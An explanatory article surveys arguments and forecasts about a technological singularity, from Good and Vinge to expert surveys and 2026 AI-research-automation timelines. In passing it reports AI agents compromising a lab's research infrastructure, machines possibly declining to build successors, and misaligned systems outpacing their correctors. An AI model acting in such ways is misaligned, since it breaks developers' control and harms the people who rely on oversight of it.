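# When a technological singularity might come, and why an attempted intelligence explosion might stall or end badly

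## What a singularity is, and how an attempt at one could fail

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines change the world too fast, and too much, for people to foresee or follow. Most writers on the subject imagine it coming about through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and years of advances arrive in months or less. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of the early arguments. People have been predicting when the singularity will happen for some sixty years, and several of the predicted dates have passed.

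### Good's argument

Later writers build on the version by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any person can, and the machines it designed would be better still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

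In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out Good's step from a better designer to a better machine. In his argument, people build the first machine that is smarter than people. That machine is a better designer than they are, so it can build something smarter than the smartest machine people could build. Because it is itself a machine people could build, it can build something smarter than itself. The same reasoning applies to whatever it builds.

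The step from one generation to the next depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. That assumption could be false, so "unquestionably" is too strong a word. In Chalmers's example of how it might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be smarter than its maker, however long this continued, but none would ever be more than about 21% beyond the starting point.

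Good's most famous sentence is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, and that it would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The date was wrong, but the guess about circuitry looks fairly accurate, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

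### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the idea in a 1983 opinion article. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), his best-known statement of it, describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This description emphasizes the limits of what people can know. Vinge compared the change to the arrival of human thought. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would differ from people roughly as much as people differ from other animals, so human forecasts of a world with such minds would not be very useful.

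Vinge described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence, of which AI was one. Large computer networks might also "wake up", people and computers might become so closely joined that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. All but the last depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his predicted date mainly on hardware's steady progress. He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. In 1996, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated 2021, a date that he later abandoned and that has now passed. Chalmers, writing in 2010, would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100.

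### The speed explosion and its four-year limit

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is smarter than the last, from a speed explosion, in which each generation is only faster. Either could in principle happen without the other. Vinge questioned how much speed alone is worth, asking whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

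The speed explosion does have the simpler arithmetic. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by designers of human ability, and that AI systems running on the latest computers become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work fit into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months:

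2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

Each step covers half of the time that remains, so the total approaches four years but never passes it. After ten doublings the machines are about a thousand times faster, with a day and a half left, and after twenty they are about a million times faster, with two minutes left. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity because the solution of the growth equation goes to infinity at a fixed date. Ordinary exponential growth has no such date. If speed kept doubling every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) draws this comparison to show that a singularity requires much more than fast growth.

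Chalmers then combines the two explosions. If each generation is twice as fast and also 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers grants that nothing physical can do this, but he replies that human thought is probably nowhere near the limits set by physics, so the process might go very far before reaching them.

Physics is a smaller worry than the assumption that every doubling takes the designers the same two years of their own time. The sum comes to four years only because of that assumption. If each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, the faster designers would only just keep up, and speed would go on doubling every two years. If the work grew faster than that, progress would slow down. Arithmetic can't settle which of these cases applies to AI research, because that depends on the returns on the research.

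### One vocabulary for several literatures

Authors use the same terms in different senses, which explains some of their disagreements about dates. In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the "singularity". One, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects technology to accelerate along smooth curves that allow fairly precise forecasts. Vinge's school emphasizes the limit on prediction, and Good's emphasizes the feedback loop. The bolder claims of the three conflict. For example, extending the present trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that people can predict what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives, which contradicts Vinge, and that such AI would not change the trend, which contradicts Good.

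Chalmers reserves "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) also distinguishes that explosion from a general economic speed-up. Its example of a speed-up is economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy in which software copies of scanned human brains do the work. That economy doubles in size within months, though nobody in it has to be smarter than a person. According to the explainer site AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) now rarely use the word "singularity".

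"Intelligence explosion" has a strict definition and a loose one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the term only where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, and call the less extreme case self-sustaining acceleration. The laws of physics rule out an intelligence explosion in this strict sense. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) set no threshold and use the term for very fast progress driven by AI, even if the pace jumps once and then stays level.

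"Recursive self-improvement" is used even less consistently. The AI company Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that this has not happened yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a news report on the same company's research agenda, used the phrase for AI that helps speed up AI research, of which Anthropic already saw early signs. The two sources can therefore seem to disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Cunningham and colleagues observe that some definitions in use would fit almost any technology in history.

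The meanings below keep these things apart.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Technological singularity | A hypothetical period of machine-driven change too fast and too large for people to foresee or follow |
| Intelligence explosion | An acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less |
| Finite-time singularity | A property of some growth equations, whose solution goes to infinity at a fixed date |
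| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress that keeps speeding up even with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware |
| Stall | The failure of an attempted intelligence explosion in which progress slows instead of running away |

### A stall and a bad outcome

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set out its aim to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It reported that it had reached its goal from the previous year of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also wrote that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that the company does not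 yet know how to safely reach a full and aligned version of it.

An attempted intelligence explosion could stall. Yudkowsky compares it to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below. The counterpart of k in AI is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and Yudkowsky calls the case below one an "intelligence fizzle". In his sketch, engineers build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, a million such machines achieve only slightly more than one, and life continues much as before for centuries. Vinge imagined a gentler stall, in which hardware levels off because nobody can automate the design work needed to improve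 it. He thought people might remember it as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

Chalmers adds obstacles that have little to do with k. An AI system might keep getting better at programming without getting better at science or politics, in which case the runaway would have little effect outside the laboratory. A war might intervene. People might also decide to stop, or the machines might decline to build successors. Chalmers considers such unwillingness the most likely obstacle.

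The other failure is that the attempt succeeds technically but harms the people who started it, a danger Good's proviso addresses. Chalmers, Yudkowsky, and Davidson and colleagues all quote Good's paragraph but stop just before the proviso, though they discuss the dangers in their own words elsewhere. Vinge quoted the paragraph in full but did not believe the proviso. He objected that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The usual worry is about a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and is more capable than the people trying to correct it.

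Whether an attempt stalls and whether it ends badly are largely separate questions. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen split Vinge's forecast into three steps: human-level AI arrives within a century (A), it rapidly and repeatedly improves itself (B), and the world changes beyond recognition (C). The probability of all three is p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B), which Nielsen thought moderate people could put anywhere from 1% to 50%. A stall would mean that B fails, but none of the steps concerns whether the changed world is a good one. Yudkowsky, who argued that an explosion would be very fast, wrote that whether it turned out well or badly would depend entirely on the machine's goals. Growth by itself also doesn't mean loss of control. The Chicago pile ran at a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its output doubled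 every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi to follow the reaction for twenty-eight minutes and then shut it down.

A stall would only partly protect against a bad ending. If it were complete and came early enough, it would remove the dangers that require machines far beyond human ability, but other dangers would remain because they don't require much growth. The speed explosion described above could stop after ten doublings and still leave designers that think a thousand times faster than people. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI never improves again, and points to its model Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. That work was defensive, but an attacker could use the same skill. Anthropic also describes a middle case, in which progress compounds while people still choose the research directions. It lists surveillance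 of whole populations and manipulation tailored to each individual among the possible uses.

The two failures can also be connected. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it under heavy restrictions, and paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks. The harm led to a slowdown even though no intelligence explosion had taken place.

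## The case for a date decades away

Forecasts of 50 to 100 years go back more than half a century, and nearly all of them are about human-level AI rather than a singularity. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. Most expected it to take fifty years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of voters said that machines would need more than fifty further years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that they never would. Müller and Bostrom (2016) give the figures for both polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Neither poll fits the common complaint, which they repeat, that predictions of AI cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever one asks.

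In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, who had studied the record of AI predictions, gave five to 100 years as his 80% estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person's mind can. The blog post *Future Studies can have great relevance to economics* quotes his estimate. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh put superhuman AI 30 or 40 years away but expected no runaway growth afterwards. Dates for the singularity itself are rarer, and the best known is Kurzweil's, around 2045.

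### Nielsen's hundred years

Nielsen, whose three steps were human-level AI (A), rapid self-improvement (B) and a transformed world (C), also used a period of 100 years, but only as a stipulation. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* he argues that nobody understands human thought well enough to put A at 1%, and that nobody can rule out unknown obstacles firmly enough to put it at 99%. He therefore allows anything from 10% to 90% for A, the same for B if A happens, and 20% to 90% for C if B happens. The extremes are:

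0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

Someone who gives each step a 50% chance gets 12.5%. A person can also expect human-level AI this century and still doubt the singularity. For example, 80% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C multiply to 16%.

One of Nielsen's readers objected that the answer depends on the number of steps. Splitting the last step in two and giving each half the same range of 20% to 90% lowers the range for C to between 4% and 81%. Nielsen replied that the formula is an identity, so an extra step changes nothing. That is true of the formula, but Nielsen chose the ranges by judgment, one step at a time, and the reader is right that more steps would have produced a lower range. The method is good at showing where two people disagree, but it is much less good at estimating a probability and can't produce a date.

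### What the surveys asked and found

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for a 50% chance was much later, 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pull a mean upwards.

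Respondents thought a fast takeoff was unlikely after that milestone. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass everyone in most professions within two years of it, and a 75% chance within thirty. On average, they gave a 31% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

The survey's results depended heavily on who replied. Walsh noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the field's 100 most cited authors, while 72 had attended conferences on AGI. The conference group gave a 90% chance of superhuman machines within thirty years of the milestone and a 24% chance of existential catastrophe. The most cited authors put those chances at 50% and 8%, and expected the milestone in 2050, ten years later than the conference group did.

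A later series of surveys avoided this problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is based on 352 replies, from 21% of the people contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 replies, or 15%. These surveys also used a stricter milestone, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group of respondents answered a question about occupations instead of tasks.

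| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that AI is vastly better than people two years after the "every task" milestone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, thirty years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |
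| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The questions in the first two rows are almost the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, yet the 2023 answers are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that some respondents may have thought the occupations question was about when employers would adopt the machines, although it was only about feasibility. The answers also depended on the question format. Respondents who named a year for each probability put the "every task" milestone 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who named a probability for each year.

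In 2016, Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over the work of an AI researcher, the job on which an intelligence explosion depends. The median answers ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had gone to university. Yet the same population expected machines to be better at every task, including AI research, in 45 years. These answers can't both be right, and anyone forecasting the singularity would need to know which one to use.

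Respondents' views on an intelligence explosion have barely changed. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents put the chance of a dramatic speed-up at 20% within two years of the milestone and 80% within thirty years.

### The 2026 panel

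The most recent dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

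Assuming that the milestone comes this century makes these dates earlier than they would otherwise be. An 80% chance that it comes this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if so, give an overall chance of 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

A system could meet the definition of AGI without ever designing a better system, so reaching this milestone would not in itself be a singularity. An intelligence explosion could also start earlier, since it needs AI that can do AI research, not AI that can do every office job. And the question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does. Questions of this type are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report on the same panel after a reader found an error in how it had presented such a question,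 according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The panelists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, and the rise of humans at level 10. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of humans. Experts gave AI an average chance of 11% of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

These surveys can supply rough inputs for Nielsen's method. The panel's figure for A is 80%, and the chance that AI becomes vastly better than people within two years, 10%, can serve as B. With 30% to 80% for C, a range that Nielsen considered moderate, the probability of a singularity this century is between 2% and 6%. If thirty years still counts as rapid, B rises to 60% and the probability of a singularity to between 14% and 38%. Most of the difference between these estimates comes from how "rapid" is defined.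 They are only illustrative, because the panel and the conference authors answered different questions.

The complaint about 25 years fits the newer surveys better than the old polls. The median date was 27 or 28 years ahead in 2012 and 2013, and 24 years ahead in both 2023 and 2026, although the 2016 and 2022 rounds gave 45 and 38 years. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, suggested that such estimates may arise when people see no clear path to a technology. Ten years may then feel like the soonest date they can reasonably give, so they choose something between ten and fifty. If so, a survey date of 2050 partly reflects that respondents don't know when the technology will arrive.

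### Why it might take that long

Interviews can supply the reasoning that surveys of dates leave out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Two others thought that a machine can easily produce ideas, but that it is hard to tell the good ones from the bad.

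Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from today's systems to automated AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles, though one professor saw none to automating a doctoral student's work. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews, but only two people dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether. To explain the split, some academics said that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career, and sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors. The 25 interviewees were a small, non-random sample: 182 people received invitations, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations.

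Sceptics outside the interviews point to other missing abilities. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* argues that AI models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text, and that more data and computing power won't solve this because the missing piece is a research idea. This is a reason to expect a delay, but nobody knows how long the research problem will stay unsolved. It is unclear, too, that an AI would need to see to do research.

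Another argument is that the abilities may arrive soon but their effects will spread slowly. The computer designer Jeff Hawkins said that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so even a very capable machine would need time to learn each field. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a forum page, collects this and similar objections, along with the reply that many copies of one machine could learn in parallel and share the results. A commenter there expected people to insist on intermediate stages lasting more than 150 years before allowing a singularity. Even after AI research is automated, the need for experiments or computing power could slow progress. These delays mostly affect the last of Nielsen's steps, in which the world changes, and don't postpone human-level AI.

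### How much a missed date should count

Sceptics also point out that earlier forecasts failed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 has not. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010 and later moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project, whose own forecasts are much earlier than the surveys', lists Moravec's dates in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) with several other forecasts based on the computing power of the brain. Two of those, made in about 2000 by Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, predicted AGI for the late 2020s and have not failed.

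How far should a missed date lower one's confidence? In the forum thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), one participant worked through an example. Suppose that in 2000 you gave a 90% chance to the creation of AI, by which the thread meant human-level AI, during the following century, and considered every year equally likely. Picture this as 100 equal chances, of which ten stand for "not this century" and ninety are spread over the hundred years, 0.9 to each. By 2011, 9.9 of the ninety have gone without any AI:

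80.1 / 90.1 = 88.9%

By 2026, 23.4 have gone:

66.6 / 76.6 = 86.9%

So 26 years without human-level AI should lower your confidence only from 90% to about 87%. If it still hadn't arrived, your confidence would fall faster, to 82% in 2050 and 47% in 2090.

The result depends mostly on the even spread, which makes every year of the century as likely as any other. A year of great advances and a year of none therefore count the same unless human-level AI arrives. The even spread also implies a long wait, since somebody who still held this view in 2026 would reach an even chance of arrival only in about 2069. The participant tried other shapes too. With a bell curve centred on 2050 and a standard deviation of ten years, confidence is still 90% in 2030 but falls to 17% by 2070, because most of the likely years have passed. A missed date therefore counts heavily only against confident early forecasts,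 such as Good's, and hardly weakens a forecast of "some time this century".

Another participant in the thread argued that if human-level AI arrives and no takeoff follows soon afterwards, we should sharply lower our estimate of the chance that one will ever happen, and that the years before human-level AI can't provide this evidence.

### Forecasts that came too late

The updating example leaves out AI progress in the meantime, which forecasters have mostly underestimated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the first results of a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts had given an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%,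 to AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did in July of that year.

A forecast about mathematics missed by more. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems by 2050, 27 years away. Their examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when the panel's experts considered the same subject in 2025, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance of a solution by 2040 and another quarter only 30%. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news'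 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

The mathematician guided the search, but he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Many of the interviewed researchers had expected good ideas to be the hardest thing to automate. One suggestion within a guided search doesn't show that a model can choose a research programme, but it makes it harder to treat ideas as a fixed barrier to automation.

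Forecasters have also had to move their dates for general AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). But in the group of individual forecasters tracked by *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), nearly everyone kept their date or moved it later during 2025. Everyone in the group who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

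AI nearly reached one of the 2026 panel's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The figure had been an hour and a half when the survey opened.

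These misses weaken any long date that depends on AI's abilities improving slowly. They are weaker evidence about how quickly those abilities change the world. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI were too optimistic about climate technology, where progress depends on building physical plants. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who expects human-level AI soon can therefore still have reason to think a transformed world is decades away, if the transformation depends on factories, laboratories and power stations. That reason is weaker for an intelligence explosion that happens mostly in software.

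## The case for a date within a few years

The forecasters who predict the earliest dates start by asking when AI will be able to do AI research. This question is narrower than the one the surveys asked, so they can leave most other professions out of the calculation. The AI Futures Project, a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, has worked out this approach in the most detail. It also publishes its revisions, so anyone can check its record.

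The group distinguishes three milestones. An automated coder is AI that programs so well that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. A superhuman AI researcher also replaces the people who decide what to try. A company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A superhuman AI researcher might know little about law or medicine, but the group expects it to speed up research so much that TED-AI follows soon.

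In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story in which a fictional company automates coding and then, over the course of 2027, reaches superintelligence. They wrote the story one period at a time, threw the result away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 as the most likely single year, though many readers took the title as a prediction that it would all happen then. Their medians were later, because AI can arrive decades late but only a year or two early. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the co-authors wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, that others on the team had later dates, and that the scenario was perhaps an "80th percentile fast" one, which means about a one in five chance of events moving at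 least as quickly as in the story.

### Extrapolating time horizons

The project's original method uses METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For several years it doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold each year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for a much larger jump, to horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but that jump had not happened.

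By early 2026 the trend looked steeper. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If that continued through 2027, AI in early 2028 could complete tasks that take a person six months. The essay judged that this would probably be enough to double the speed of AI companies' research, and that progress would then steepen further. But its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks), and companies can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up a large part of their computing budget. The measure covers only coding tasks, and some of METR's staff suspected that noise had inflated the latest estimates.

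To get a date from the trend, a forecaster also has to guess which time horizon amounts to full automation of coding. Kokotajlo had required AI to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but in April he lowered the requirement to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At a doubling time of four months, his estimate by then, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

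Even the lower requirement is far above the 3.1 hours that METR reported in May 2026, since a working year has about 2,000 hours:

2,000 / 3.1 ≈ 645 ≈ 2^9.3

9.3 doublings × 4 months ≈ 37 months

That leads to the middle of 2029, a year later than Kokotajlo's median at the time. An earlier date requires the doublings to keep getting shorter, and people disagree strongly about by how much. The project came to see this as a serious weakness of the method. It also doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

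The medians for an automated coder nonetheless moved in one direction during 2026.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The late dates in the first row came after the project rebuilt its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The evidence that surprised the project in November 2026 is directly relevant to this assumption.

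### How the 2025 predictions scored

Another way to forecast is to compare the pace of events with a detailed scenario, then adjust the scenario's remaining dates to match. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75% with more data.

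The story's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Individual results varied widely around this average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which prediction is used, because the originally published curve contained an error. The speed-up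 of AI research by AI, the quantity closest to an intelligence explosion, was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had come to think they had initially overestimated it.

The average is a rough guide because it combines such different things. Revenue and data centres can be on schedule without any feedback loop, so 65% or 75% measures how accurate the forecast was about the industry more than how close the industry is to automating itself.

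### Extrapolating labour uplift

In August the project adopted a method that depends less on an arbitrary threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate labour uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially.

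Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19:

19 ≈ 2^4.25

4.25 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months

If the count starts in mid-August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the project's full model, delays this by less than four months.

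The present uplift matters much more, and it is poorly known. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which would push the date back to between May 2029 and spring 2030. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might stop them from using it. The doubling time is no more certain. The staff surveys imply about two months, or three and a half after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

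The project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and found that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But each method needs several numbers that the forecasters choose by judgment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling his own inputs for it. The agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be if independent forecasters had produced the estimates.

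Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The forecast of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from this that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

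For progress to run at 1.7 times its normal pace, researchers would have to work far more than 1.7 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training, which AI assistance doesn't multiply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated very roughly that researchers would have to work ten times as fast to double the overall pace.

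The November update uses several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder of the earlier updates.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation filtered to match the observed acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
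| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research that is automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from their results. In the project's model, it rises with AI capability from the level of an ordinary researcher to that of the best in the world. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives September 2027 or July 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters.

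The next method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each additional point has lately multiplied the speed of research by a larger factor than the point before, and the method extrapolates the growth of that factor. It gives a date of December 2027 if Anthropic's staff are right about their own speed-up, and July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago.

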